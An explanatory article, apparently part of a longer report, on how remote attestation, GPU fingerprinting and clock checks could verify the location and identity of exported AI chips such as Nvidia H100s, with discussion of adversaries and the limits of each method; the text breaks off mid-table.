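# Remote attestation of hardware clocks and keys for verifying AI compute

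## Remote attestation and the claims made about AI chips

Remote attestation is a computer security technique in which a device produces a signed statement about its identity or state, and a distant party checks it. The technique is already in ordinary use. Google uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report proposed using the same kind of feature to govern AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models.

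Suppose a regulator has licensed the export of 2,000 such chips to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. A year later, an official wants to know whether they are still there without travelling to Malaysia to count them. The file contains a licence, a shipping record and the owner's assurance, all of which would be the same if the owner had since sold half the chips.

The worry is plausible. A November 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, describes Southeast Asia as an important transit point for restricted chips on their way to China. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed over suspected diversion, and in April 2026 the landlord of its Malaysian data centre ended its contract and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity. Megaspeed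 denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive has said that his company counted every one of the GPUs, but outsiders cannot verify this. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a survey by more than thirty researchers, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) wrote more generally that nobody could know where a chip was or who owned it after export.

An official checking that chips are "still there" may want to confirm that they are in the building named on the licence, or only that they are not in a country the export rules forbid. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats these as separate problems and finds the second easier. A method precise enough to show that chips in Singapore are not in Shanghai may be unable to tell Singapore from Kuala Lumpur, which is only about 300 km away.

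### Signatures, certificates and nonces

A public-key signature scheme uses two linked numbers: a private key *sk*, which its holder keeps secret, and a public key *pk*, which anyone may have. The holder signs a message *m* by computing *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone else can check the signature by running Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns yes or no. A signature made with *sk* on *m* always passes. Without *sk*, no feasible amount of computing will produce a passing signature on a message the holder never signed, even for someone who has collected thousands of signatures on other messages. Changing even one character of *m* makes the signature fail. Signing does not hide the message, which anyone can read in transit unless it is also encrypted.

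IAPS gives mobile phones as an everyday example of remote attestation. Each handset transmits an identity number when it joins a network, and the network checks the number against a list of stolen phones. This is a weak form of attestation, because anyone who learns the number can program another device to send it. By contrast, a chip that signs data proves that it can use a secret key without ever sending the key.

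A public key is a number, and nothing in it identifies a particular chip. The link comes from a certificate, a statement such as "this public key belongs to chip 4471" signed by somebody the verifier already trusts, which for hardware is normally the manufacturer. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of how remote attestation fits together, gives the example of a manufacturer's certificate for a public key whose private half is known only inside the device. The verifier needs the manufacturer's own public key in advance and has to trust the manufacturer to certify honestly. This makes the manufacturer a root of trust. If it lies or loses control of its signing key, every later check can pass even though the key doesn't belong to the chip named in the certificate.

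The last ingredient is a nonce, a random number that the verifier sends as its question and uses only once, to keep the owner from reusing old answers. If the verifier sent each day's date instead, the owner could have the chip sign the next 365 dates on the first evening, sell the chip, and still reply on time for a year. A 256-bit nonce has about 10^77 possible values, so an owner who had stored a trillion earlier replies would have about a 1 in 10^65 chance that one of them matched the next nonce.

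### One exchange, step by step

A challenge-response protocol puts these parts together. In the Malaysian case it would run roughly as follows.

1. Before export, the manufacturer gives each chip a private key (its attestation key) and signs a certificate that pairs the matching public key with the chip's serial number. The regulator files the certificate with the licence.
2. A year later the regulator's server draws a nonce, notes the time on its own clock and sends the nonce to the data centre.
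3. An ordinary computer in the data centre, under the owner's control, hands the nonce to the chip.
4. The chip joins the nonce to whatever else it has to report, for instance its firmware version, and signs the whole with its private key.
5. The reply travels back, and the server notes the time of arrival.
6. The server checks that the certificate carries the manufacturer's signature, that the chip's signature passes under the certified key, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the serial number is on the licence.

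The party that runs step 6 need not be the one that acts on the result. Birkholz and colleagues call the party that appraises the evidence the "verifier" and the party that uses the verdict the "relying party". TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* describes new Nvidia requirements for cloud companies outside the United States, under which Nvidia would verify the identity and location of hardware during inspections by the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. The agency would then rely on Nvidia, which sells the chips, for both the certificates and the check.

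If the verifier sent the nonce at time *t*₁ and received a valid reply at *t*₂, the signature must have been made between *t*₁ and *t*₂. This conclusion does not depend on any clock in Malaysia. However, the contents of the signed message may be much older, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. For example, a device may record its firmware version when it starts up, store the value, and sign it weeks later when asked. The verifier cannot detect this delay from the nonce.

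### What the verifier may want to conclude

A valid, fresh reply establishes only a narrow fact, but people want to draw broad conclusions from it. The following sections discuss six of these conclusions separately, ordered so that each relies on at least one premise that the previous one didn't need.

1. *This key answered.* The verifier needs a sound signature scheme and an unpredictable nonce, and nothing more. No hardware has come into it yet. A laptop with a copy of the private key would give exactly the same reply.

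2. *This chip answered.* Now the private key must exist inside one chip and nowhere else. Birkholz and colleagues treat this as something that designers have to achieve, against the device's owner if necessary, and they include the factory: where a manufacturer generates the key outside the device and copies it in, a second copy has existed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the protection of this key the main security issue for checking locations remotely, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

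3. *Its clock is right.* A chip can sign a time as easily as a firmware version. The signature then establishes what time the chip reported. Whether the report was true depends on a trusted clock, meaning one that the chip's holder cannot set, stop or alter undetected. Many devices lack one. In many of today's protected processor environments, according to Birkholz and colleagues, the only available clock sits outside the protected part.

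4. *It is within a given distance.* No signal exceeds a known maximum speed, so a quick reply rules out a distant chip. The new premises concern the other end of the line: the server that sent the challenge must be where the verifier thinks it is, and must time the reply honestly. A slow reply rules out very little, since a chip next door can also be slow.

5. *This computation ran on it at this time.* Signing a nonce takes a moment. For the rest of the day the chip could train a model or stand idle, and its replies would look the same. So some trustworthy part of the hardware has to observe the work and tie it to a signature. Reuel and colleagues suggest that a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor, could sign a hash (a short fingerprint) of a computation's inputs and outputs. They add that the firmware to do this on existing hardware was lacking.

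6. *This party operates it.* Here the premises stop being about physics or silicon. A chip in Kuala Lumpur may belong to a Malaysian company that rents it to a customer in a third country, and the customer may be a front for somebody else. To name the operator, a verifier needs ownership records, rental contracts and identity checks, and has to trust whoever keeps them. The gap already matters to policy. Malaysia and Singapore, as Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports, are the subject of new US rules on remote access to GPU servers, where the user may be abroad although the chip has not moved.

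Not every claim on the list depends on the one before it. The fourth does not need the third, because the distant server does the timing. IAPS says that a location scheme should be able to rely on the servers' timekeeping alone. The fifth does not need the fourth, since a chip could prove what it computed without proving where. Nearly all the claims depend on the second, however, because if the key has leaked, the time, distance and computation may all be those of another machine.

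Engineers who study these mechanisms also distinguish between them. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat the verification of training, of how chips are wired together, and of location as separate mechanisms with separate attacks. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms individually on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. A regulator therefore learns very little from the statement that "AI chips can attest" without also being told what they can attest to.

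### Who wants the evidence

Export-control authorities have the most immediate use for location attestation. They could use it to check whether a licensed chip has left its declared site. A chip that stops responding may only be broken or switched off, but investigators would know to check it first. Honest owners have an interest too. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if owners could cheaply show that they still hold their chips, governments would have less reason to extend export controls to the third countries through which smugglers work. IAPS likewise describes the scheme as a way for owners to make checkable claims about approximate location, not as a tracking device that somebody else switches on.

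States that signed an agreement to limit AI development would need to verify each other's compliance. Scher and Thiergart use a bilateral deal between the United States and China as their test case. Inspectors with cameras could start immediately, but they would need access to the data centres. Remote attestation doesn't require a visit and may disclose only a chip's general location, but it needs chips that are far harder to tamper with than those now on sale.

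Reuel and colleagues mention compliance with local data laws as a second reason to verify chip location. A hospital that must keep patient records in one country, for example, would want more than its cloud provider's promise that the processing happens there. Most of the published methods for locating a machine by its response time were developed for this kind of use. According to IAPS, their designers had in mind a provider that secretly moves data abroad to save money, in breach of contract. Such a provider is a fairly mild opponent, so a method that works against it may not work against a smuggler.

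### Three classes of adversary

Brass and Aarne use three classes, borrowed from CNAS, to describe how severe an adversary to expect. In security, an "adversary" is anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including an otherwise respectable company that wants to dodge a rule.

| Class | Spending on attacks | Attitude to discovery | Example | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Little | Strongly averse | A US technology company under domestic regulation | Basic security |
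| Covertly adversarial | Substantial | Wants to avoid it | An international shell company that buys controlled chips | Exceptionally secure software or hardware |
| Openly adversarial | Very large | Indifferent | A rogue state or its intelligence agency | Provably secure software or hardware |

The same signed reply from Kuala Lumpur deserves a different level of trust in each row. An established cloud provider would gain little by forging it and could lose its licence. A shell company that has already resold the chips has a strong motive to forge it, but only if the forgery stays hidden, so even a modest chance of detection is some deterrent. Only a strong mechanism can prevent forgery by a state that does not care about discovery, and that state can also decline to answer.

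The classes combine a large budget with a willingness to cheat openly, but an attacker can have one without the other. IAPS places the harder cases of treaty verification in the last row. Yet Scher and Thiergart, who assume that the cheaters are well-resourced states, expect violations of a ban on large training runs to be covert. Such a state has the budget of the third class and the caution of the second. Its caution partly helps the verifier, because a state that fears discovery has to keep every reply consistent for years. Attackers in all three classes have the chip in their own building, and CNAS warns that commercial security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

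In 2024, Reuel and colleagues listed both parts of the Malaysian official's problem as unsolved: detecting a chip's location accurately and giving the chip an identity that is hard to fake. Candidates for the identity included identifiers engraved during manufacture and "physical unclonable functions", circuits that use the random variation between chips as a fingerprint. The survey left open how secure either would be and how much it would reduce performance. Nvidia now offers software that uses operating data and network delays to estimate where its GPUs are, as Tom's Hardware reports, but it runs as an agent that the customer installs on machines the customer controls.

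## What a signed response shows about a chip's private key

Nvidia's current data-centre GPUs can already sign the answer to a challenge as part of confidential computing, a set of hardware protections for people who rent computers from somebody they do not fully trust. For example, before a hospital runs patient records through a model on a cloud company's GPUs, it can ask for signed evidence that each GPU is a genuine Nvidia product with the protections switched on.

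The regulator in the Malaysian example would use the same feature for a different purpose. Any genuine GPU will do for the hospital, but the regulator wants the particular chip whose serial number is on the licence. The hospital also controls the software on the part of the machine it rents, whereas in the regulator's case the owner of the chips controls everything.

Nvidia introduced the feature with its Hopper generation, including the H100 and H200, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs how it works on the H100. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* adds the later Blackwell and Rubin generations, and its release notes (2025) include the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, a Blackwell card outside the main data-centre line. Support in other companies' software is narrower. Intel (2026), whose verification service can check Nvidia GPUs,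 lists the H100 and B200 as validated, and one of its client programs works only on servers with confidential mode switched on. On Hopper, that mode slows the movement of data in and out of the GPU, but heavy calculation runs at close to normal speed, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026).

### How an H100 signs a report

Each H100 leaves the factory with a unique, permanent secret number, its Device Identity Key, burned into fuses on the silicon. Only one small security processor on the GPU can read it, according to Gu and colleagues. They had to piece the design together from patents, a conference talk, open-source driver code and intercepted messages, because Nvidia has not published most of the details. In the patents, a processor called SEC2 handles attestation, but in the talk, a different processor, the FSP, does. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security,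 since both processors are inside the part of the chip that a user has to trust anyway.

The GPU signs reports with an attestation key rather than its identity key. At startup, it checks that its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) carries Nvidia's signature, then derives the attestation key pair from the fused secret and a hash of the firmware. A GPU with different firmware therefore has a different attestation key, although its identity key stays the same. The GPU uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the public half of the attestation key pair.

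Five certificates link the final signature to Nvidia. Nvidia's root certificate is at the top, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the Nvidia authority that certifies individual chips, the chip's identity key and the chip's attestation key. The GPU supplies the last two. The driver, the program the server uses to communicate with the GPU, supplies the other three. Whoever runs the server could tamper with the driver, so the verifier discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain.

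The verifier's nonce, which is 32 bytes long in Intel's documentation, also reaches the GPU through the driver, and the signed report comes back the same way. An owner who has altered the driver can delay or discard the report, but cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, and a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads Nvidia's approved hashes for those versions and compares them with the report. A mismatch means the GPU is not in a state Nvidia has approved. The report also shows whether the GPU is in developer mode, as an article on the H100 in ACM Queue explains. In that mode, performance counters that could leak information about a customer's work become readable.

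With Intel's service, the server sends this evidence to Intel, and Intel forwards the GPU's part to Nvidia for a verdict. One request covers up to eight GPUs, so the 2,000 chips near Kuala Lumpur would take at least 250 requests. Intel publishes a sample verdict for a set of Blackwell GPUs. Each chip's entry lists an identifier, the model, the nonce, the driver version and many test results, such as that the signature passed and that secure boot was on. The entries have no field for the chip's location, its owner or the work it has been doing.

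Intel can also use its own software to compare the hashes, but it still gets the approved hashes and the revocation data from Nvidia. In the usual arrangement, Intel's service returns an error and no verdict when Nvidia's service is down. If all of an owner's chips failed the check at around the same time, a regulator would have to rule out such an outage before suspecting the owner.

When a customer wants to check only the GPU, Intel's client software generates the nonce on the customer's side. That is acceptable for a hospital, but a regulator would need this part of the design changed, because an owner who chose the nonce could collect signed responses in advance.

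### What the maker does not promise

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Nvidia's own account of the system, lists the threats it is supposed to withstand, including software attacks, a return to older software versions, replays of earlier messages and "basic physical attacks", such as eavesdropping on the connections between components. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. Gu and colleagues place opening the chip package to probe its wiring among the excluded attacks, and describe it as difficult and likely to destroy the silicon.

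A hospital can accept these exclusions fairly easily, because its cloud provider is unlikely to take GPUs apart to read patient records, and the hospital will notice if the service stops. A regulator's adversary holds the chips and can stop answering, so the exclusions leave out most of what the regulator has to guard against.

Gloria Z (2026) draws a similar contrast in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. In confidential computing, the usual adversary is a dishonest provider that wants to cut corners for profit. Under a treaty, the adversary may be a state with a large intelligence service, influence over the chip makers, and access to the data centres before inspection begins.

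Systems built on these GPUs can inherit the same exclusions. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of generative AI models, assumes the H100 hardware is trusted and excludes physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another. These assumptions are reasonable for studying models, but export-control officials are concerned about chips being moved.

### From a valid signature to a particular chip

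Suppose the regulator sends a nonce and gets back a signature that verifies under a certificate chain leading to chip 4471. The regulator can conclude that chip 4471 made the signature only if five more things are true.

1. Nvidia issued the certificate for a key in chip 4471 and not for a key held somewhere else.
2. Whoever generated the key, or injected it into the chip, kept it secret.
3. The key exists in chip 4471 only.
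4. Nobody can extract it.
5. The chip signs only what its own logic has produced.

The reply contains no evidence for any of these, so the regulator has to base its confidence on what it knows about the factory and the chip's design, and on the results of other people's attempts to break the chip.

### Trusting the manufacturer

Gloria Z finds the origin of the keys the hardest part of the arrangement to accept. A few companies generate the keys and fuse them into the chips. Anyone who has such a key, or can certify one, can in principle produce a valid report about any firmware without having the chip.

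Keeping a chip's private key secret and controlling which keys get certified are separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. If each chip generated its own key internally, no factory computer would ever hold a copy, but anyone who controlled Nvidia's certifying key could still certify a different key under chip 4471's serial number. They could also certify keys for any number of chips that don't exist, whereas an attacker who extracts keys from chips has to do so one chip at a time.

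Whether a verifier can trust the chip maker not to forge replies depends on who is checking whom. A US regulator checking chips in Malaysia has to assume that Nvidia will not forge replies for a customer. Nvidia earns money from that customer, but it also depends on the regulator for export licences, so the assumption looks reasonable. A Chinese inspector checking data centres in the United States would also have to rely on Nvidia, but the US government might ask it to forge replies. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to depend only on hardware makers headquartered in the same country.

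She suggests using keys from several parties to spread the trust, which would make a forgery harder to arrange and hide. Open hardware designs are another partial remedy. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security circuits, and some such designs are already in commercial products. Outsiders can check the designs for flaws and hidden features, but they still need some assurance that the factory followed them. An auditor with access to the factory could provide it, but the other side would then have to trust the auditor.

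### Copies and extraction

A second copy of the key would be very hard to notice. If the regulator sends one challenge at a time and gets one correct answer to each, it can't tell which copy produced the answers. A leak is also hard to repair. In Intel's sample verdict, the chip's certificate expires on the last day of 9999, so in practice it never lapses. Nvidia can revoke the certificate, but only after somebody discovers the leak.

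The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that researchers with physical access to servers and equipment costing less than $1,000 had obtained secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. The attack also undermined Nvidia GPU attestation, which, according to SecurityWeek, relies on those processors. Intel (2025) and AMD (2025) both replied that such physical attacks are outside what their products protect against, and AMD said it planned no mitigation.

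These keys came from the central processors (CPUs). Intel recommends checking the CPU and the GPU together, because a GPU alone cannot keep a customer's data confidential. The finding is therefore serious for the hospital, which needs both. A regulator who only wants to identify a GPU can check the GPU's own signature, which does not involve the CPU's key. For that regulator, the finding is mainly a warning that an attacker may need little money once the machine is in their own building. The finding matters more directly to anyone who wants proof of what a computation did, since that proof would normally depend on the CPU as well.

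Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, think that an adversary with physical access and specialised laboratory equipment might be able to extract the key fused into the GPU, but they did not attempt it.

Even then, a smuggler would have to extract the key without ruining the chip, because the aim is to run the chip in one country while using its key to answer challenges in another. Every chip also has its own key, so diverting a thousand chips would take a thousand successful extractions. This probably puts the approach out of reach for a small shell company at present, but a state could spend heavily on developing a reliable method and spread the cost over many thousands of chips. O'Gara and colleagues therefore call for protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. One proposed protection is an enclosure that shows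 signs of tampering.

### What the chip will sign

Someone who controlled the firmware that writes the reports could get a false report signed even if the key never left the chip. Nvidia's main protection is secure boot, in which the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed and the hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset. Deriving the attestation key from the firmware hash also helps, because altered firmware would produce a different key.

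Both protections depend on Nvidia, which signs the firmware and publishes the approved hashes. They also assume that approved firmware has no serious flaws. Gloria Z argues that once Nvidia or another vendor fixes a flaw, verifiers should immediately treat machines running the old version as insecure. An export regulator would then need a rule for owners who are slow to update, because an honest owner with old firmware and a dishonest one exploiting the flaw could send the same report.

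Gu and colleagues examined some of the ways the host server can access the GPU. They read every address in a 16-megabyte block of control registers, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on. With the mode on, 99.78 per cent of the reads returned zero. But 1,042 of them still returned other values, and Nvidia has published no full description of what these registers do. The experiment did not connect any of these registers with the signing key. The weaknesses the team found were mostly in the traffic between CPU and GPU, where some information about commands travels unencrypted. This is mildly reassuring, but the team was studying whether a customer's data could leak or be altered, not whether an owner could obtain a false signature.

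The report also leaves out much of the system around the chip. On the Blackwell B300, several customers can share the switches that connect the GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* found that a customer could verify each GPU's mode and readiness, but not the switch-management software or the routing tables that determine which GPUs can reach each other. Eight valid signatures would therefore identify eight chips without reliably showing how they are connected.

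Even if all five premises hold, the regulator learns only that chip 4471 signed the report, not that the chip is in the machine that delivered it. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. Under this protocol, a customer could check a legitimate server and still send data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none of them prevented this. The flaw affected products in use, including the system that Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. The Malaysian official could similarly receive a valid signature from the licensed address while the chip that made it is somewhere else.

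### Recognising a chip by its manufacturing differences

Tee and Happel propose identifying the GPU without a key. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips, even between chips of the same model. If a program can measure these differences reliably, the measurements can serve as a fingerprint, and an attacker has no stored key to steal.

Somebody runs the program on every chip before sale and records the results. After the sale, a trusted server has the chip run the program again and compares the new result with the record. Tee and Happel give the program a seed instead of a nonce. The seed is a number that changes the test and therefore the expected result.

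In the test, a program makes the GPU's many identical calculating units, called streaming multiprocessors, race to add one to a shared counter in repeated rounds. The order in which they reach the counter varies from chip to chip. The seed determines which thread in each unit takes part in a given round and how long it waits before starting. Tee and Happel refined the program by trial and error because they could not study the GPU's internal workings in detail.

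They tested it on 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud rental service. They ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they registered eight runs and kept the other two for later checks. The program then matched each new fingerprint to the closest registered one. A single run identified the correct GPU 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5). When they used two runs and kept the better match, accuracy rose to 100 per cent (interval 98.5 to 100). A further test on eight GPUs with 16 seeds confirmed that different seeds give clearly different fingerprints.

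This is a good result for a simple method that uses no machine learning. Guessing would have been right about 4 per cent of the time. But the experiment covered only 24 chips, and 2,000 would be much harder to tell apart. Even at the same error rate of 1.2 per cent, each round of checks would misidentify about 24 of the 2,000 chips. Tee and Happel expect that identifying more chips would require more fingerprints per chip.

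The experiment was also easier than the regulator's task. Every GPU in the test was in the register, so the program only had to find the nearest match. The regulator needs to know whether a reply came from chip 4471 or from an unregistered chip, so it has to decide how close a match must be. Some fingerprints from the same GPU differed considerably between runs. A strict limit would therefore sometimes reject honest owners, and a loose one might accept a substitute.

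The results also don't show whether a fingerprint lasts. Tee and Happel say this would need testing over the life of a GPU, after transport and restarts, and across a range of temperatures. If fingerprints drift with age or heat, a chip that passed at the factory could fail three years later in a hot server room. Recording each chip under several conditions might help, but it would make registration take longer.

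The hardest requirement to meet is that nobody can produce the right answer in time without the chip. An adversary might find a way to simulate the GPU, or to run the test faster than expected and use the saved time to hide a longer signal path. Tee and Happel have not shown that either is impossible. They expect that finding out will take repeated attempts to break the method, preferably by people with inside knowledge of how the GPU works. The test's length is a problem even if neither attack works, because a 1 per cent variation in a 2.9-second run is 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal in optical fibre to travel roughly 2,900 km and back.

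The method also requires the fingerprint register to be kept secret. Unlike a list of public keys, the register contains the actual answers, so anyone who obtained it could reply on behalf of every chip in it. It would need about as much protection as Nvidia's certifying key does now. The register would also eventually run out of seeds, because each challenge uses one up and all of them have to be registered before the chip is sold. At eight registration runs per seed, registering enough seeds for weekly checks over five years would take about 1.7 hours of testing per chip, which seems affordable for a product as expensive as a data-centre GPU.

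In return, the verifier no longer has to trust the manufacturer's certificates. Two rival states could each test the chips and keep separate registers, if both had access to the chips at the start. This may be the method's biggest advantage for a treaty. Tee and Happel also suggest keeping many different test programs in reserve, so that an adversary who has broken the known ones could still face an unfamiliar one in the next challenge. But the verifier would have to run those programs on every chip at registration and keep them secret from the owner until they were needed.

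### Topology certificates

A second proposal addresses GPUs that cannot produce an Nvidia attestation, or whose users cannot access the feature. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) considers a customer who has rented a GPU and suspects that the provider has substituted a different one, moved the job or lied about the location. The customer can run ordinary programs on the GPU but cannot read its serial number or firmware.

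Their program measures how long each streaming multiprocessor takes to fetch data from different regions of memory. Some are physically nearer to a given region than others, so the result is a kind of map, a table of delays with a row for each unit. Software then reduces the raw measurements *R* to a short statistical summary *S* and builds a certificate

*C* = H(source) ‖ H(config) ‖ H(*S*) ‖ H(*R*) ‖ *M*,

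where H is a hash function, "source" is the program's code, "config" its settings, *M* a record of the device and the decision rule, and ‖ means that the parts stand one after another. A verifier recomputes the hashes of the summary, code and settings, checks that they agree with *C*, and applies the decision rule to *S*. This needs no GPU.

Alpay and Alpay tried the method on five rented GPUs. To test whether the map is stable, they kept an RTX 5090, a consumer card, under full load for six hours and measured it about once a minute. The typical variation for one multiprocessor was 0.09 clock cycles, against an average delay of about 350, and every later map correlated with the first at above 0.9997. The measurement is clearly not just noise, though six hours is a short part of a chip's life.

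The delays also revealed the type of GPU. A program that forced the GPU to fetch data from main memory produced a different pattern of delays for each of three GPU generations.

| GPU | Generation | Multiprocessors | Pattern in the delays | Extra delay between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Volta | 80 | No division | None |
| H200 | Hopper | 132 | Two halves of 66 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | Blackwell | 148 | Two halves of 74 | 30 cycles |

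The B200 has two pieces of silicon in one package, and the extra 30 cycles are the time it takes to cross from one to the other. A provider that charged for a B200 but supplied a V100 would have to imitate this pattern, which is harder than putting a false model name on an invoice.

The evidence for identifying an individual chip is much weaker. Alpay and Alpay report that a classifier assigned measurements to the correct one of two chips with 100 per cent accuracy. However, the chips were different products, an RTX 5090 with 170 multiprocessors and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188, so counting the multiprocessors would have been enough to distinguish them. They acknowledge that the test does not establish a difference between two chips of the same model, and they rely on earlier research for that. Tee and Happel's results with 24 H200s are more relevant, although they come from a different measurement.

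The certificate can also include network measurements of location. Timings from 168 measuring points placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations that Alpay and Alpay tried. The V100 was placed within 270 km of its claimed location. An earlier attempt with only 30 measuring points was much less precise and could not rule out Reykjavik for a machine said to be in Sofia.

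Alpay and Alpay suggest that the method could help enforce chip export rules because the fingerprint would tie the network timing to one particular chip, but the design does not support this well. A hash shows that the numbers have not changed since the hash was computed, but anyone can compute one without a key, including an owner who has made the numbers up or copied them from an earlier measurement. For the B200, the timed replies came from an open network port on the server, not from the GPU, so the certificate puts two measurements in one file without proving that they describe the same machine. A customer who runs the program personally has some protection against invented numbers, but a regulator who receives the file from the owner has very little.

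Alpay and Alpay acknowledge several other limits. The certificate proves that the measured evidence is consistent, but not that the firmware is intact. An owner with physical control can cut the power or refuse to run the program, and Alpay and Alpay describe the checks as suited to cooperative hosts. They regard the manufacturer's attestation as the stronger evidence where a GPU supports it.

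## What a signed response shows about a chip's clock

Suppose chip 4471 answers the regulator's challenge at noon with a signed reading of three seconds past noon. Even if the key is secure, what the regulator can infer about the time depends on where the chip got the reading.

Every electronic clock counts regular pulses from an oscillator, usually a quartz crystal. If nothing can lower the count, the counter is called a monotonic counter, and it can put events in order without giving their dates. To keep civil time, a counter also needs somebody to supply the date at some point in the count, as a time server does for a laptop. A trusted clock must also be beyond the holder's control. A cheap quartz clock with its own battery inside a sealed enclosure might qualify, but a far more accurate clock that takes its time from the owner's network would not.

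### Measuring the offset

The regulator's server sends a nonce at time *t*₁ and receives the signed reading *C* at time *t*₄, both by the server's own clock. The chip read its clock at some moment *t* in between. The offset θ, meaning how far the chip's clock is ahead of true time, is *C* − *t*. Because *t* lies between *t*₁ and *t*₄,

*C* − *t*₄ ≤ θ ≤ *C* − *t*₁.

For example, if the nonce leaves at 12:00:00.000, the reply arrives at 12:00:00.040, and the signed reading is 12:00:03.000, the chip's clock is between 2.960 and 3.000 seconds fast. This range is 40 milliseconds wide, equal to the round-trip time.

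The middle of the range, 2.980 seconds, is at most 20 milliseconds from the true offset. It is the best guess if the signal took equally long in each direction, but an owner can make it a poor guess by delaying the signal in only one direction. A longer delay widens the range but cannot push the true offset outside it. Repeating the exchange, say twenty times within a few seconds, can narrow the range again, because the true offset must lie where all twenty ranges overlap.

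For the calculation to be correct, the chip must read its clock after the nonce arrives, because a reading stored a minute earlier would make an accurate clock look a minute slow. The server's clock must also be right, because any error in it carries over to the result.

### Measuring the drift

Drift takes two exchanges. If they happen a time *T* apart, with round trips *R*₁ and *R*₂, and the middles of the two ranges are θ₁ and θ₂, then the clock has gained or lost time at the rate

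*r* = (θ₂ − θ₁) / *T*, with an error of at most (*R*₁ + *R*₂) / 2*T*.

With 40-millisecond round trips, each offset is uncertain by ±20 milliseconds, so the difference between the two offsets is uncertain by ±40. Dividing by the time between the exchanges gives the uncertainty in the clock's rate, which is about ±11 parts per million (ppm) for exchanges an hour apart, ±0.46 ppm for a day and ±0.07 ppm for a week. An ordinary quartz crystal can be wrong by about 20 ppm, or 1.7 seconds a day. That is more than forty times the uncertainty for exchanges a day apart, so it is easy to see, but it would be hard to measure with exchanges an hour apart.

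The result is an average. A clock that ran slow all morning and fast all afternoon could have an average drift of zero.

### Which clock produced the reading

Any time source that agrees with the readings to within these margins will pass the test. The reading could come from a crystal inside the GPU, from the server's motherboard, or from an internet time service that the owner's software consults before giving the GPU a number to sign. The regulator can attribute the reading to a particular clock only if the key signs readings from that clock and nothing else. The exchange provides no evidence of this, so the assurance has to come from the chip's design, as does the assurance that the chip signs only what its own logic has produced.

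Drift is weak evidence of a clock's identity. Crystals differ, so a regulator might record that chip 4471 usually gains 12 ppm. But if the crystals' rates were spread evenly from −20 to +20 ppm, a daily check would divide the 2,000 licensed chips into only about 43 distinguishable groups of some 46 chips each. The owner could also measure the 12 ppm as easily as the regulator can, and have software reproduce it.

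Suppose the server corrects the chip's clock over the network every hour. The regulator finds an offset of a few milliseconds and no measurable drift. If the chip has a cheap crystal, this result suggests that something is correcting the clock, but an excellent oscillator would give the same readings. The correction does no harm if the regulator only wants to know that the clock was right at the moment of the check, but it matters a great deal if the regulator needs a clock that the owner cannot influence, because whoever supplies the corrections can also supply false ones.

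An outage is easier to detect if the clock stops when the power fails. After a six-hour outage the chip's reading is six hours behind, which over a day is an apparent drift of −25 per cent, far more than any working crystal would produce. But the gap disappears if the server's software sets the clock forward when the power returns, as honest administrators would normally want it to. The regulator would then need a separate record of the interruption.

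The hardest case is a clock that somebody changes after one check and corrects before the next. Both checks pass, although every timestamp the chip signed in between may be false. Checking at unpredictable times helps only if the chip itself restricts changes to its clock, because the challenge reaches the chip through a computer that the owner controls. If the owner's software can set the clock, it can hold the challenge, correct the clock, and then pass the challenge on, adding perhaps a few milliseconds to the round trip.

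### The Trusted Platform Module's signed time

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in most modern PCs and many servers, has such restrictions. Its industry specification, the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), defines a command, TPM2_GetTime, that returns a signed report of the module's timing values. The figures below come from that 2019 revision, but the latest version dates from March 2026, according to the group's list of releases, *TPM 2.0 Library*.

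| Value in the report | What it records | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Milliseconds since the timing circuit last received power | Power loss returns it to zero. Software cannot set it |
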